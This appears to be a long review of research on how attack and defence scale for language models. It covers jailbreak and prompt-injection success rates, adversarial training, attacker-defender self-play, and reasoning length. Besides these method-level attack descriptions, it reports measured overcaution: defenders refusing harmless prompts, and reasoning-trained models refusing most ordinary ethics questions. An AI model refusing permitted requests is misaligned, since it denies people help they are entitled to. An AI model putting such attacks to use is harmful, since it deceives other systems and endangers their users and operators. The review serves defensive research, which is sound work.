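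Opus 4.7 was the strongest attacker on average and also the easiest target, which should not happen if a single capability drives both skills. Nogueira and colleagues describe the difference between attackers as the largest asymmetry they measured, but the averages in their table vary more across targets (11% to 51%) than across attackers (12% to 41%). The topic mattered even more. Opus got a copy of itself to write all 30 essays promoting creationism, a flat Earth and climate denial, but none of the ten denying the Holocaust.

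The experiment tests the curve imperfectly because the attackers kept their refusal training. Some of the low figures come from attackers that declined to argue the case, and Grok rarely used the fallback approach suggested in its instructions. The judge was also strict with the targets. In at least five of the ten climate conversations between copies of Opus, it counted a breach even though the target had insisted on a line describing its essay as one-sided.

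Model size also did not predict resistance in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which applied one multi-turn attack to ten models, with 100 harmful requests each. The attack searches through many branching conversations, so its attack success rate (ASR) reflects many attempts at each request. It succeeded on at least 97% of requests against both the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth likewise found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models without safety training are not consistently more robust.

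Model size and exam scores are different measures of capability, and an attack's success rate does little to distinguish strong targets from weak ones when the attack breaks nearly all of them. The number of queries the attacker needed distinguished them better. The more resistant models required between 13,000 and 24,000 queries per 100 requests. The most resistant was Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers.

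Models from a single developer do not line up neatly either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a simple persuasion attack, with no feedback and no search, on three Claude models. It worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as Fable 5, the curve predicts that the same attacker should do no better against it, yet the rate was 18 times as high. To explain that difference by capability alone, the curve would need the newer model's exam score to drop from, say, 90% to about 62%. (This applies a slope fitted to 25 attempts to single attempts, so it is only a rough guide.)

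The most effective kind of attack also differed between these Claude models, so a developer that defends only against the strongest attack on its last model may be preparing for the wrong one. A single ASR for each target can hide this difference.

*ACEA* (2026) tests attackers against defence systems placed around a target model, and the target again made the biggest difference. With the same attacker and the same weak defence, the ASR per round was zero against one target and 70% against another (21 breaches in 30 rounds). Switching one target to its most permissive preset barely changed the ASR, which was 10% with the preset and 13% with none. Using a weaker model inside the defence system made a difference only when the software framework around it was also weakened.

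An airline could upgrade the model inside a good checking system and see no change in its attack success rate (ASR), because the system was already stopping every attack. The same upgrade might help a lot if the checks around the model were poor, but the gap formula has no term for those checks.

### When stronger attackers gain nothing

The attacker's half of the curve also has an exception. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender that tries to mislead its attacker. In a typical scenario, the attacker tries to find out which team an employee called Diana works in. Both sides know the company's structure, and the attacker may already know her division. The defender has to convince the attacker of a wrong answer without knowing which facts the attacker can check.

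Xiao and colleagues measured how often the defender fooled the attacker, so a high figure is good for the defence. This figure is not simply 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR). A defender that refuses every sensitive question may well keep Diana's team secret, but it fools the attacker less than 1% of the time because the attacker realises what the defender is doing.

In one comparison, the defender was always Qwen3-14B, a small open model, while the attacker ran on different models with the same instructions.

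| Attacker's model | Conversations in which Qwen3-14B fooled it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7% |

Stronger attackers were no harder to fool, and GPT-5.4 was apparently easier to fool. With 150 conversations per attacker, the differences among the Gemini models could easily be due to chance, but the gap of almost 15 points between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash probably isn't.

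Xiao and colleagues argue that the attacker's instructions matter more than its model. They gave the Gemini 3 Flash attacker new instructions, such as telling it to cross-examine the defender or bluff about what it already knew. Bluffing cut the success rate of a Gemini 3 Pro defender from 57.8% to 28.0%, and that of a GPT-5.4 defender from 51.1% to 24.7%. Both effects are much larger than any in the table above.

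However, the two comparisons used different defenders. Against Qwen3-14B, the defender in the table, the bluffing script made almost no difference: success went from 36.0% to 34.0%. A better script clearly helped against strong defenders, while a stronger attacking model did not help against a weak one. The experiments don't show whether a stronger attacking model would help against a strong defender, because every attack on the strong defenders used Gemini 3 Flash.

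A more capable attacker also has less room to outperform a weaker one in this task than in a jailbreak. The attacker can catch a lie only if it conflicts with the company's structure, something the attacker already knows or an earlier answer, so an attacker that starts with no facts about Diana may have no way to detect a false but consistent story. Its instructions also tell it when to lower its trust and when to give up, whereas in a jailbreak it would have to work out its next move from the refusal it had just received.

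More capable models defended better, but knowing what the attacker knew helped far more. Against the ordinary script, the Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 defenders both succeeded much more often than Qwen3-14B, which succeeded 36.0% of the time. Telling the Qwen3-14B defender what the attacker already knew raised its success rate to 68.0%, higher than either larger model achieved without that information. The same information raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 58.7% to 99.3%.

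## Training compute: adversarial training and self-play

A developer can also strengthen a defender without changing its base model by using more computation for *adversarial training*, which trains the model to resist attacks that have succeeded against it. An airline might collect the false stories that have won refunds and train its refund model to reject them. Attackers can also use more computation, either to search longer for a working attack or to train a model to write attacks. Howe and colleagues measured both sides' computation together and found that equal increases favored the attacker, though the defender's position improved with larger models.

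### The training loop

Howe and colleagues mostly tested classifiers, which sort texts into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeds if it makes a classifier mislabel a text that it labelled correctly before. Starting from a model that already did its task well, the researchers repeated four steps:

1. Attack 200 of the ordinary training texts, with the current version of the model as the target.
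2. Add the attacked texts to a pool that also holds those from earlier rounds.
3. Put together 1,000 training texts, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the ordinary data. The draw favours recent attacks and attacks that the model handles badly.
4. Train the model to label these texts correctly, save a copy and return to step 1.

The ordinary texts preserve the model's performance on its original task, and accuracy on texts without attacks usually stayed level or improved. The attacks had to get stronger as training went on, from 8 search steps to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working. The defender's compute includes both this search and the training itself.

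Each of the three attacks adds a short string of word fragments to the text. The simplest tries random strings until one works. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts from an arbitrary string and uses the target's weights to choose which fragment to swap at each step. BEAST builds its string one fragment at a time, keeping the most promising versions, and doesn't need the weights. A stronger attacker here means only a longer search, because none of the attacks involves planning or reasoning about the target.

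The targets came from Pythia, a family of research models in many sizes, and from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the ASR of a 128-step GCG search from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the ASR below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, cutting the ASR of one GCG attack from 50% to under 10% took a hundred-thousandth of the computation used in a model's original training.

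### Doubling both budgets

Longer searches raised the attack success rate (ASR) smoothly, both before and after adversarial training. The logit of the ASR rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of attack compute, so the odds of success grew roughly as a power of attack compute.

Howe and colleagues then estimated how much computation an attacker must use per text to reach an ASR of 2%, and plotted it against the computation used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its computation, the attacker has to double its own to stay at 2%. Every slope they measured was below 1, for every model size.

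If the slope is 0.6, doubling defence compute multiplies the compute needed for an attack by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. An attacker that has also doubled its compute then has about 1.3 times what it needs for a 2% ASR, so its ASR rises above 2%. The table continues the example and also assumes that the odds of success grow in proportion to attack compute.

| Increase in both budgets | Increase in the cost of reaching 2% | Attacker's budget relative to that cost | New ASR |
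|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 4.0 times | 2.5 times | 4.9% |
| 100 times | 16 times | 6.3 times | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 16 times | 24% |

Adversarial training can still be a good investment when the slope is below 1, because the defender pays once to protect every text, while the attacker pays for each text it attacks. Say the airline spends $1 million on adversarial training and each attack costs $1. Doubling the training costs the airline another $1 million and adds about 50 cents to the cost of each attack, so after about two million attempts, the upgrade has cost attackers more than it cost the airline. The slopes show that added resources favor attackers in these tests, but not which side has the advantage at equal resources.

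The curves for larger models lie higher on the plot, which means that an attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues argue that if this pattern continues, a developer that keeps increasing both model size and adversarial training could eventually make attack require more compute than defence.

Some of this shift occurs because larger targets take more compute to run. All three attacks query the model at every step, so a search of the same length takes about ten times as much compute against a model ten times the size. An attacker that uses a free chat service doesn't have to supply that compute. The defence budget on the plot also excludes the compute used to build the larger model. A developer that wants the larger model anyway gets the added protection for little extra compute, but building one for security alone would take a lot.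 Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given ASR, but more compute in total, because each round took more.

### Attacks outside the training set

A defender rarely knows which attack is coming, so the airline needs training against one attack to protect it from others. Howe and colleagues tested whether it does by training models against one attack and then attacking them with a different one.

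Training models against GCG attacks protected them, at every size, against BEAST, the weaker attack, and against longer GCG searches than the training had used. Training against random strings helped much less. It lowered GCG's attack success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and it helped larger models even less.

The models' resistance also depended on the position of the added string, which always came at the end of the text in training. When the researchers put it nine-tenths of the way through instead, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model reliably benefited from its training, though they ran this test only once per model because it needed so much compute. The models had apparently learned something closer to ignoring odd text near the end than ignoring it anywhere. Against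 the unfamiliar attacks, the slopes on the balance plot were even worse for the defender.

A model that handles refund requests and has learned to reject forged cancellation notices might also reject reworded ones, but still approve a refund for an invented bereavement. Larger models seem to generalise further, but even the largest had limits.

These results come from adversarial training with GCG. Howe and colleagues point out that other forms of adversarial training find attacks with less compute, which could change the slopes in the defender's favour, and that companies usually combine training with filters. The results also come from classifiers with only two possible answers, whereas a refund model has to hold a conversation. The most important difference for a contest between equal models is probably that GCG starts afresh on each text, while a model that writes attacks can get better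 at it.

### How self-play works

In *self-play*, an attacker and a defender train together, each learning from the other's current behaviour. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well.

At the airline, a round might go as follows. The attacker receives a goal, such as a refund for a flight that left on time, and writes sixteen stories. The defender responds to each one. A judge, which could be ordinary code or another model, gives the attacker 1 point for each forbidden refund and 0 for each failure. The training program then computes an *advantage* for each story, which sets how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

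advantage = (story's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If four of the sixteen stories work, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful story gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all sixteen work, or none do, every advantage is zero, so an attacker can't learn from an opponent it always beats or never beats. The defender trains the same way, with a score for refusing the forbidden refunds.

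The scoring has to rule out trivial wins, such as a defender refusing every request. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the attacker harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The attacker rewrites the harmless requests to look suspicious and scores if the defender refuses them. It loses points if its rewriting makes a harmless request harmful or a harmful one harmless.

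Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of game would produce a perfectly safe defender if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the proof, a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less than zero. Since the defender can always refuse, it must score at least zero at equilibrium. If any prompt still drew answers with a negative average score, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

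"Safe" here means rated safe by the judge, and real training stops well short of equilibrium. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. The original model had an ASR of 74%. Training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts lowered this to 51%, and self-play lowered it to 37%, which is still far from the guarantee. Both methods included some ordinary conversation training and took almost the same time on another model of similar design, so the result is good evidence that training works better against an attacker that keeps learning.

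### Why attackers repeat themselves

When an attacker model is rewarded only for success, training does not encourage it to look for a second attack once it has a good one. If one attack works 60% of the time and another 50%, each round of training will usually make the first more common, until the model almost never uses the second.

Tava (2026) observed this over 24 rounds in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each round, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests to Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a smaller model. Tava converted the attacks into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request. The table gives variety as a fraction of its starting value. To compare attackers fairly, Tava measured every ASR against the original, untrained defender, using 26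 other requests.

| Training | Variety after 12 rounds | Variety after 24 rounds | ASR after 24 rounds, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender never changes | 0.50 | 0.52 | 77% |
| Defender trains every second round | 0.89 | 0.55 | 96% |
| Same, with the attacker learning at half speed | 0.995 | 0.71 | 50% |

A defender that kept changing delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. The delay may also be partly due to chance, because Tava ran each version only once, and the first two versions had already diverged before the defender's first update.

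By the end of the run with a changing defender, 83–88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Late in the run, these attacks worked 62% of the time, and attacks with other openings worked 52% of the time. This ten-point difference was apparently enough for one opening to displace most others. Tava concludes that this most likely happened because attacks were rewarded only for success, and training then amplified small differences between them.

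Self-play preserved more variety in Liu and colleagues' experiments than in Tava's. When their attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. When both sides trained, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The difference from Tava's results might be because Liu's defender trained continuously, while Tava's took only about a dozen small training steps every second round. If so, a defender has to change a lot during training to keep the attacker's tactics varied.

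The loss matters much more to the defender than to the attacker. Tava's attackers started with a first-attempt ASR of 4%, and by the end every version broke all 26 test requests within eight attempts at each. A fraudster with one reliable story doesn't need another until the airline detects it. But if the airline trains its refund model against that fraudster, the model will get the same story thousands of times and learn little about other stories.

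### One model in both roles, or two

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam method uses a single model as both attacker and defender, so the two always have the same weights. Training the model in one role can therefore change how it behaves in the other. For example, training the defender to refuse harmful requests may make the attacker start refusing to write attacks. Liu and colleagues normalise the scores for each role separately, which they found critical for getting one model to learn from opposite rewards.

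Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that when attacker and defender share weights, their opposing goals pull those weights in conflicting directions, so they use separate models. An off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 model often refused to act as the attacker, so they first fine-tuned the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then took turns training while the other stayed fixed.

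In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC produced a more resistant defender than Self-RedTeam. PAIR, an attack that revises its request after each refusal, had an attack success rate of 44% against the original model, 32% after Self-RedTeam and 25% after MAGIC. The gap was smaller for multi-turn attacks. With ten strategies allowed per request, their success rate was 95% against the original model, 90% after Self-RedTeam and 85% after MAGIC.

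MAGIC's lead may be due to something other than separate weights. The 20 strategies also gave its attacker a head start, and the two methods used different judges during training. To test the effect of sharing weights, researchers would have to use the same training examples and judge for both methods.

A third method gives both roles to one model but adds a memory of its failures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, store the attacks that beat the defender and the goals for which the attacker couldn't find a working attack. Without such a memory, a defender that has moved on to new attacks can forget how to resist old ones. The training program chooses which failures to revisit by computing a priority for each:

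priority = (1 − *r*) + *c* × √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)).

Here *r* is the latest score on that case, *n* is the number of times the model has revisited it, *N* is the number of stored cases, and *c* sets how much to favour rarely revisited cases. A case gets high priority if the model still does badly on it or has rarely revisited it, and it leaves the memory once the score is good enough.

Wang and colleagues report that their method cut PAIR's ASR against Qwen2.5-7B from 80% to 2%. This doesn't show that memory is better than separate weights, even though the result looks far better than those of the other two methods, because the groups used different requests and different judges. Before any extra training, the same attack on the same model had an ASR of 31% for Liu and colleagues, 44% for Wen and colleagues and 80% for Wang and colleagues, so comparisons within each paper are much safer than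 comparisons between them.

### Self-play on the scale of a commercial model

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest published experiment, in which OpenAI trained an attacker starting from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

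GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. In a typical exercise, the defender is doing an ordinary job, such as searching the web or editing code, and GPT-Red may change one thing the defender reads. GPT-Red scores if the defender carries out the forbidden action, such as sending private data to a stranger. It scores nothing if it changes something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender scores for ignoring the injection and finishing its original job, so it can't win by stopping work. GPT-Red can also test drafts on the defender before submitting one.

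In early trials with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues responded by training GPT-Red against many defenders at once, including earlier models that resist different attacks. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. In a related test with nine fixed defenders, many attacks that worked on one failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor attacks to each defender.

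A smaller experiment compared three kinds of training partner for the same defender. With self-play, the defender became resistant faster and ended up more resistant than it did with a fixed attacker, even one that could test its drafts. Later versions of the attacker also beat nearly all versions of the defender more often than earlier attackers did, so the attacker improved overall rather than swapping old skills for new ones. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but were worse against others.

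OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. It tested the trained model by having GPT-Red attack it in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition that OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-Red's average attack success rate across attempts was below 4%. Each GPT model since GPT-5.3 had done better than the one before.

OpenAI also ran harder tests. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and all coding-agent tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted about 50% to 89% of attacks. Scoring errors account for some of the failures, but the range is wide enough to show that resistance still depends heavily on the kind of attack.

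These results are impressive for defence, but they are weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence because the defender trained last. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adapt its drafts during the test, but it couldn't retrain. Criminals attacking a finished product can train against it after its own training has ended.

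Wallace and colleagues also did not vary the attacker's and defender's budgets against each other. OpenAI has used stronger attackers for each new model since GPT-5.2, but the models also improved in other ways, so the falling attack success rate (ASR) has several possible causes. Measuring a slope like the ones from Howe and colleagues would mean training attackers and defenders on several budgets each, then playing every attacker against every defender. That would be very expensive at this scale, but a cheaper version with small models would still be useful.

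### Whether stronger attackers train stronger defenders

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training against a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender, using two existing methods for training prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. While training against Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacker succeeded at least once on 69% of the practice tasks, and RL-Hammer's on 33%. The researchers then trained defenders on each attacker's successful injections and tested them with three attacks they had not seen in training, two of which allowed about 250 attempts per task. The table gives each defender's highest attack success rate (ASR) across the three attacks. Fine-tuning here means training the defender to copy its own correct behaviour from the same task without an injection.

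| Defender and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Training against PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of four cases, but only the first gap is large. The test had 40 tasks, so each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points. On Llama, the two attackers had also been about equally successful in practice (27% and 25%), so the Llama rows provide little evidence about the effect of a stronger attacker.

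The Qwen defender that trained on RL-Hammer's attacks might owe some of its 20-point advantage in resistance to doing less, since it completed 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% for the one that trained on PISmith's. Still, PISmith's attacks clearly didn't produce a better defender, even though they succeeded twice as often in practice and supplied far more training examples (7,132 against 4,282).

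He and colleagues think the extra examples mostly reworded the same few strategies. To check, they had a language model describe how each injection worked and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained unfamiliar attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.2 while the collection of attacks kept growing. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early stages.

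Both methods already rewarded variety, but only in wording, which an attacker can vary by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues instead give a successful attack a bonus of 1 minus its score on the current list of strategies, so an attack that the list explains completely earns no bonus. Failed attacks also earn no bonus, which prevents the attacker from being rewarded for text that is new but meaningless. With this bonus, the score on unfamiliar attacks rose to about 0.6 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

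Wen and colleagues tested *MAGIC* by removing one part of the method at a time. In these ablations, they trained Qwen2.5-7B against attackers of different strengths, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of ready-made adversarial prompts and how often the model answered harmless prompts designed to look harmful.

| Attacker during training | ASR on harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
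|---|---|---|
| No extra training of the defender | 70% | 99% |
| None, only plain harmful requests | 13% | 50% |
| Original model, without attack training | 8% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned attacker that then stays fixed | 13% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned attacker that keeps learning | 20% | 97% |

Of the four training methods, training against an attacker that kept learning produced the defender with the highest ASR. That defender was also the most useful, answering almost as many harmless prompts as the original model. This may be because a skilled attacker is good at making harmless requests look bad as well as harmful ones look innocent, so the defender has to learn to tell them apart instead of refusing whatever looks odd. Training against the weak attacker would give the airline a lower ASR, but it would also turn away more honest customers, so the airline might well prefer the stronger attacker.

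The full PIPETTE method is also designed to avoid that trade-off. Besides rewarding new strategies, it trains the defender with feedback on individual words, so that the defender learns to ignore an injection without abandoning the task around it. The three models trained this way had ASRs between 0% and 10% against the attacks that could revise their injections over about 250 attempts, and they remained nearly as good at ordinary tasks as before. The attackers in those tests were small models that searched for injections without further training. An attacker trained against the finished defender, with as large a budget as the defender had, would be a harder test.

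## Longer reasoning by the attacker and by the defender

Adversarial training uses compute before the airline deploys its refund model. Both sides can also use more inference compute once a conversation has begun. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer or user can usually set how long it reasons. Longer reasoning helps defenders most when the policy is precise and the reasoning stays private. It helps them little when the policy is vague, and some reasoning models are also very good attackers.

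Most experiments on defence measure the effect of letting a model reason for longer, while the best-known experiment on attack compares models trained to reason with one that wasn't. Unlike longer reasoning, training a model to reason changes its weights, and may change what the model refuses even when it reasons only briefly.

### How reasoning can protect a defender

Suppose a customer pastes in a message that seems to come from the airline's head office and authorises a refund. A model that answers immediately may agree within its first few words. A model that reasons first can recall the refund rule, notice that the message arrived in the customer's text and so has only the customer's authority, and check its draft reply before sending it. Each step could help the model catch the trick, but it could also lead the model to convince itself that the refund is justified.

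*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for a safe response. The model must be able to distinguish the parts of its input, a policy must cover the case, and the model must have learned that policy and be able to apply it to unfamiliar inputs. The paper presents longer reasoning as helping only with applying the policy. If a model has not been told a company's refund rule, for example, longer reasoning will not supply it.

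### Tests on OpenAI's first reasoning models

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, at several levels of reasoning and without adversarial training against the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7, so it was clear whether an attack had worked.

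| Attack | Effect of longer reasoning on the attacker's success |
|---|---|
| Many examples of wrong answers, in arithmetic tasks | Falls towards zero |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Falls to zero in most settings |
| 35 known jailbreaks, with harmful requests | Falls fairly steadily |
| A model that rewrites the request after each failure, up to 25 attempts, with harmful requests | Hardly changes |
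| Direct changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model | Usually falls, but strong versions still work |
| Altered images | Falls, but stays high |

In one recorded case, o1 noticed that all the examples gave 42 as the answer, considered following the pattern, and then worked out that its instructions told it to ignore the examples. Very little reasoning sometimes protected the model by accident. The attack that asked it to multiply by 7 failed at the lowest amounts of reasoning, apparently because the model wasn't reasoning enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded more often when the model reasoned a little more, but its success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased further.

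The rewriting attacker did well on harmful requests because it could change what it was asking for. Early on, it usually removed any sign of bad intent. The target then often gave general information that the judge counted as a breach, although OpenAI's policy may have allowed it. For example, when the attacker turned a request for help with plagiarism into a question about how people had got away with it in the past, the target gave a broad account of the subject. Zaremba and colleagues blame the mismatch between judge and policy rather than any weakness in the model's reasoning. That explanation is fair, but someone worried about poisons will care whether the answer helps a poisoner, even if the policy allows it.

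An airline can remove some of this ambiguity by replacing a rule like "refund in exceptional circumstances" with "refund only if we cancelled the flight", which gives the model a definite condition to reason about. Under the vaguer rule, a fraudster can argue that their circumstances are exceptional, and a model that reasons for longer may just accept more circumstances as exceptional.

OpenAI also had forty human testers attack o1-preview without knowing how much the model was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average was near 16 at each of the three middle levels, but there were only 20 successful attacks per level, so small differences mean little. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

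Attackers can also target the length of the reasoning. One attack that shortens a model's reasoning made o1-mini much easier to break and o1-preview somewhat easier. Developers can easily detect unusually short reasoning. At every setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, though difficult cases might also cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

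### Harmful goals that nobody states

A model can fail to follow a clear policy because it doesn't recognise that the policy applies. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, scattered the fragments through a text and asked a neutral question that required the model to put them together. When the text contained the whole request in one place, 15 leading models responded safely at least 95% of the time on average. When the models had to infer a missing link between four fragments, the rate fell to 52% for short texts and 40% for texts of 64,000 *tokens*, the pieces of words that models read and write.

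The models were good at inferring harmless goals from similar fragments, so they probably understood the harmful ones as well and helped anyway. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models refused much more often when they reasoned longer, rejecting 27.0% of inferred goals at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Their reasoning suggested that this was partly because they noticed the harmful intent. Refusals rose less from medium to high effort than from low to medium, and at high effort the models still failed to refuse about a fifth of the goals.

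This attack works only if the target model can reason well enough to assemble the request. The same reasoning ability can stop the attack if the model also uses it to evaluate whether it should help.

### Open models, and reasoning that attackers can see

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the defence experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They stopped the reasoning at a set number of tokens, or added the word "Wait" if the model tried to finish early. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the ASR of single prompt injections against Alibaba's QwQ-32B fell from about 65% to 25%. The ASR of single attempts to extract a secret from the model's instructions fell from about 40% to 20%.

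They credit much of this gain to prompts that explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions in the data. On plainly harmful requests, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every limit. The results for o1 were similar, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning. They counted an attack as successful if forbidden text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was fine. By this standard, prompt injections against R1-Qwen-14B succeeded about 10% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and more than 80% of the time with 16,000.

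Their explanation applies the formula for repeated attempts to each token of the defender's reasoning, so longer reasoning has the same effect as more attempts by the attacker. If each token has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance that the reasoning does so at some point is at least about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If the airline's instructions contain a staff discount code and it appears in the reasoning, a customer who reads the reasoning gets the code even if the final answer leaves it out. But if the model considers a forbidden refund and then decides against it, the airline loses no money. For attacks that aim at an action, the reversal comes largely from a stricter definition of a breach.

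Some risks remain even when the reasoning is hidden. Many models can use tools while they reason, so the refund model might issue a refund halfway through and only later conclude that it shouldn't have. Attackers may also get a model to repeat its hidden reasoning. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attacks that put harmful content into the reasoning of commercial models without changing their final answers, so a filter that checks only final answers would miss them. These attacks had an average ASR of 83.6%.

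An attacker that knows what a model's reasoning looks like can also forge it. GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, wrote a fake search result that imitated the defender's private reasoning and included a made-up policy. Wallace and colleagues report that the defender mistook it for its own earlier reasoning and sent out simulated user data. During its training, GPT-Red could sometimes see the defender's full reasoning, which most outsiders can't. Still, the attack exploited the step that should have protected the model, which was noticing whose instruction it was reading.

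### Why robust models gain more from reasoning

Longer reasoning also gives the defender only limited help against altered images. In the o1 experiments, images with small changes designed to fool a different model had an ASR of 46%, and the most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the *robustness from inference compute hypothesis* (RICH), which holds that extra inference compute helps a defender more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model has to understand an input before it can apply a rule to it, so if it misreads an image, longer reasoning mostly builds on the mistake.

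McDonald and colleagues first tested whether an instruction to ignore text in an image would protect three models with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker used each model's weights to adjust the image to try to make the model produce an insult. The table gives the attacker's *loss* after 300 steps. The loss measures how unlikely the insult still was, so a higher loss is better for the defender.

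| Earlier adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Heavy | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already hard to attack. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the difference in the bottom row is far larger than the variation between runs.

That test varied an instruction, not the length of the reasoning, and in another the researchers added compute by repeating an instruction. Their evidence on reasoning itself comes from InternVL 3.5, an open model that reasons about images. Longer reasoning helped it little until they gave the part that processes images some adversarial training. Shown an altered picture of a weevil, the adversarially trained version mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning and named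 it correctly. The original version mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it wasn't there and gave the wrong answer.

If the hypothesis also holds for text, adversarial training and longer reasoning help the defender more together than separately. A refund model that was never trained on forged cancellation notices might use its extra reasoning time to justify accepting one. After training on a few hundred forgeries, it might use that time to check the flight number. Applying the hypothesis to text is an extrapolation, because the experiments on robust and fragile models all used images.

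### Training a model to reason

Developers usually make a reasoning model by giving an existing chat model further training, which can make it less reliable at refusing harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after such training. Some had learned from written examples of reasoning, some through reinforcement learning, and some through distillation, which means imitating a stronger reasoning model.

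Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, but the share of adversarial requests that distilled models resisted in a test fell from 80% to 20%. An airline that chose its refund model by mathematics scores would therefore have chosen one that was more vulnerable to fraudsters.

The models became more permissive in some ways and more restrictive in others. Those that learned from written examples refused 83% of ordinary questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% before. Distilled models less often declined questions about events after their training, which they had no information about. Kini and colleagues found that the models whose outputs had changed most overall tended to have the worst losses.

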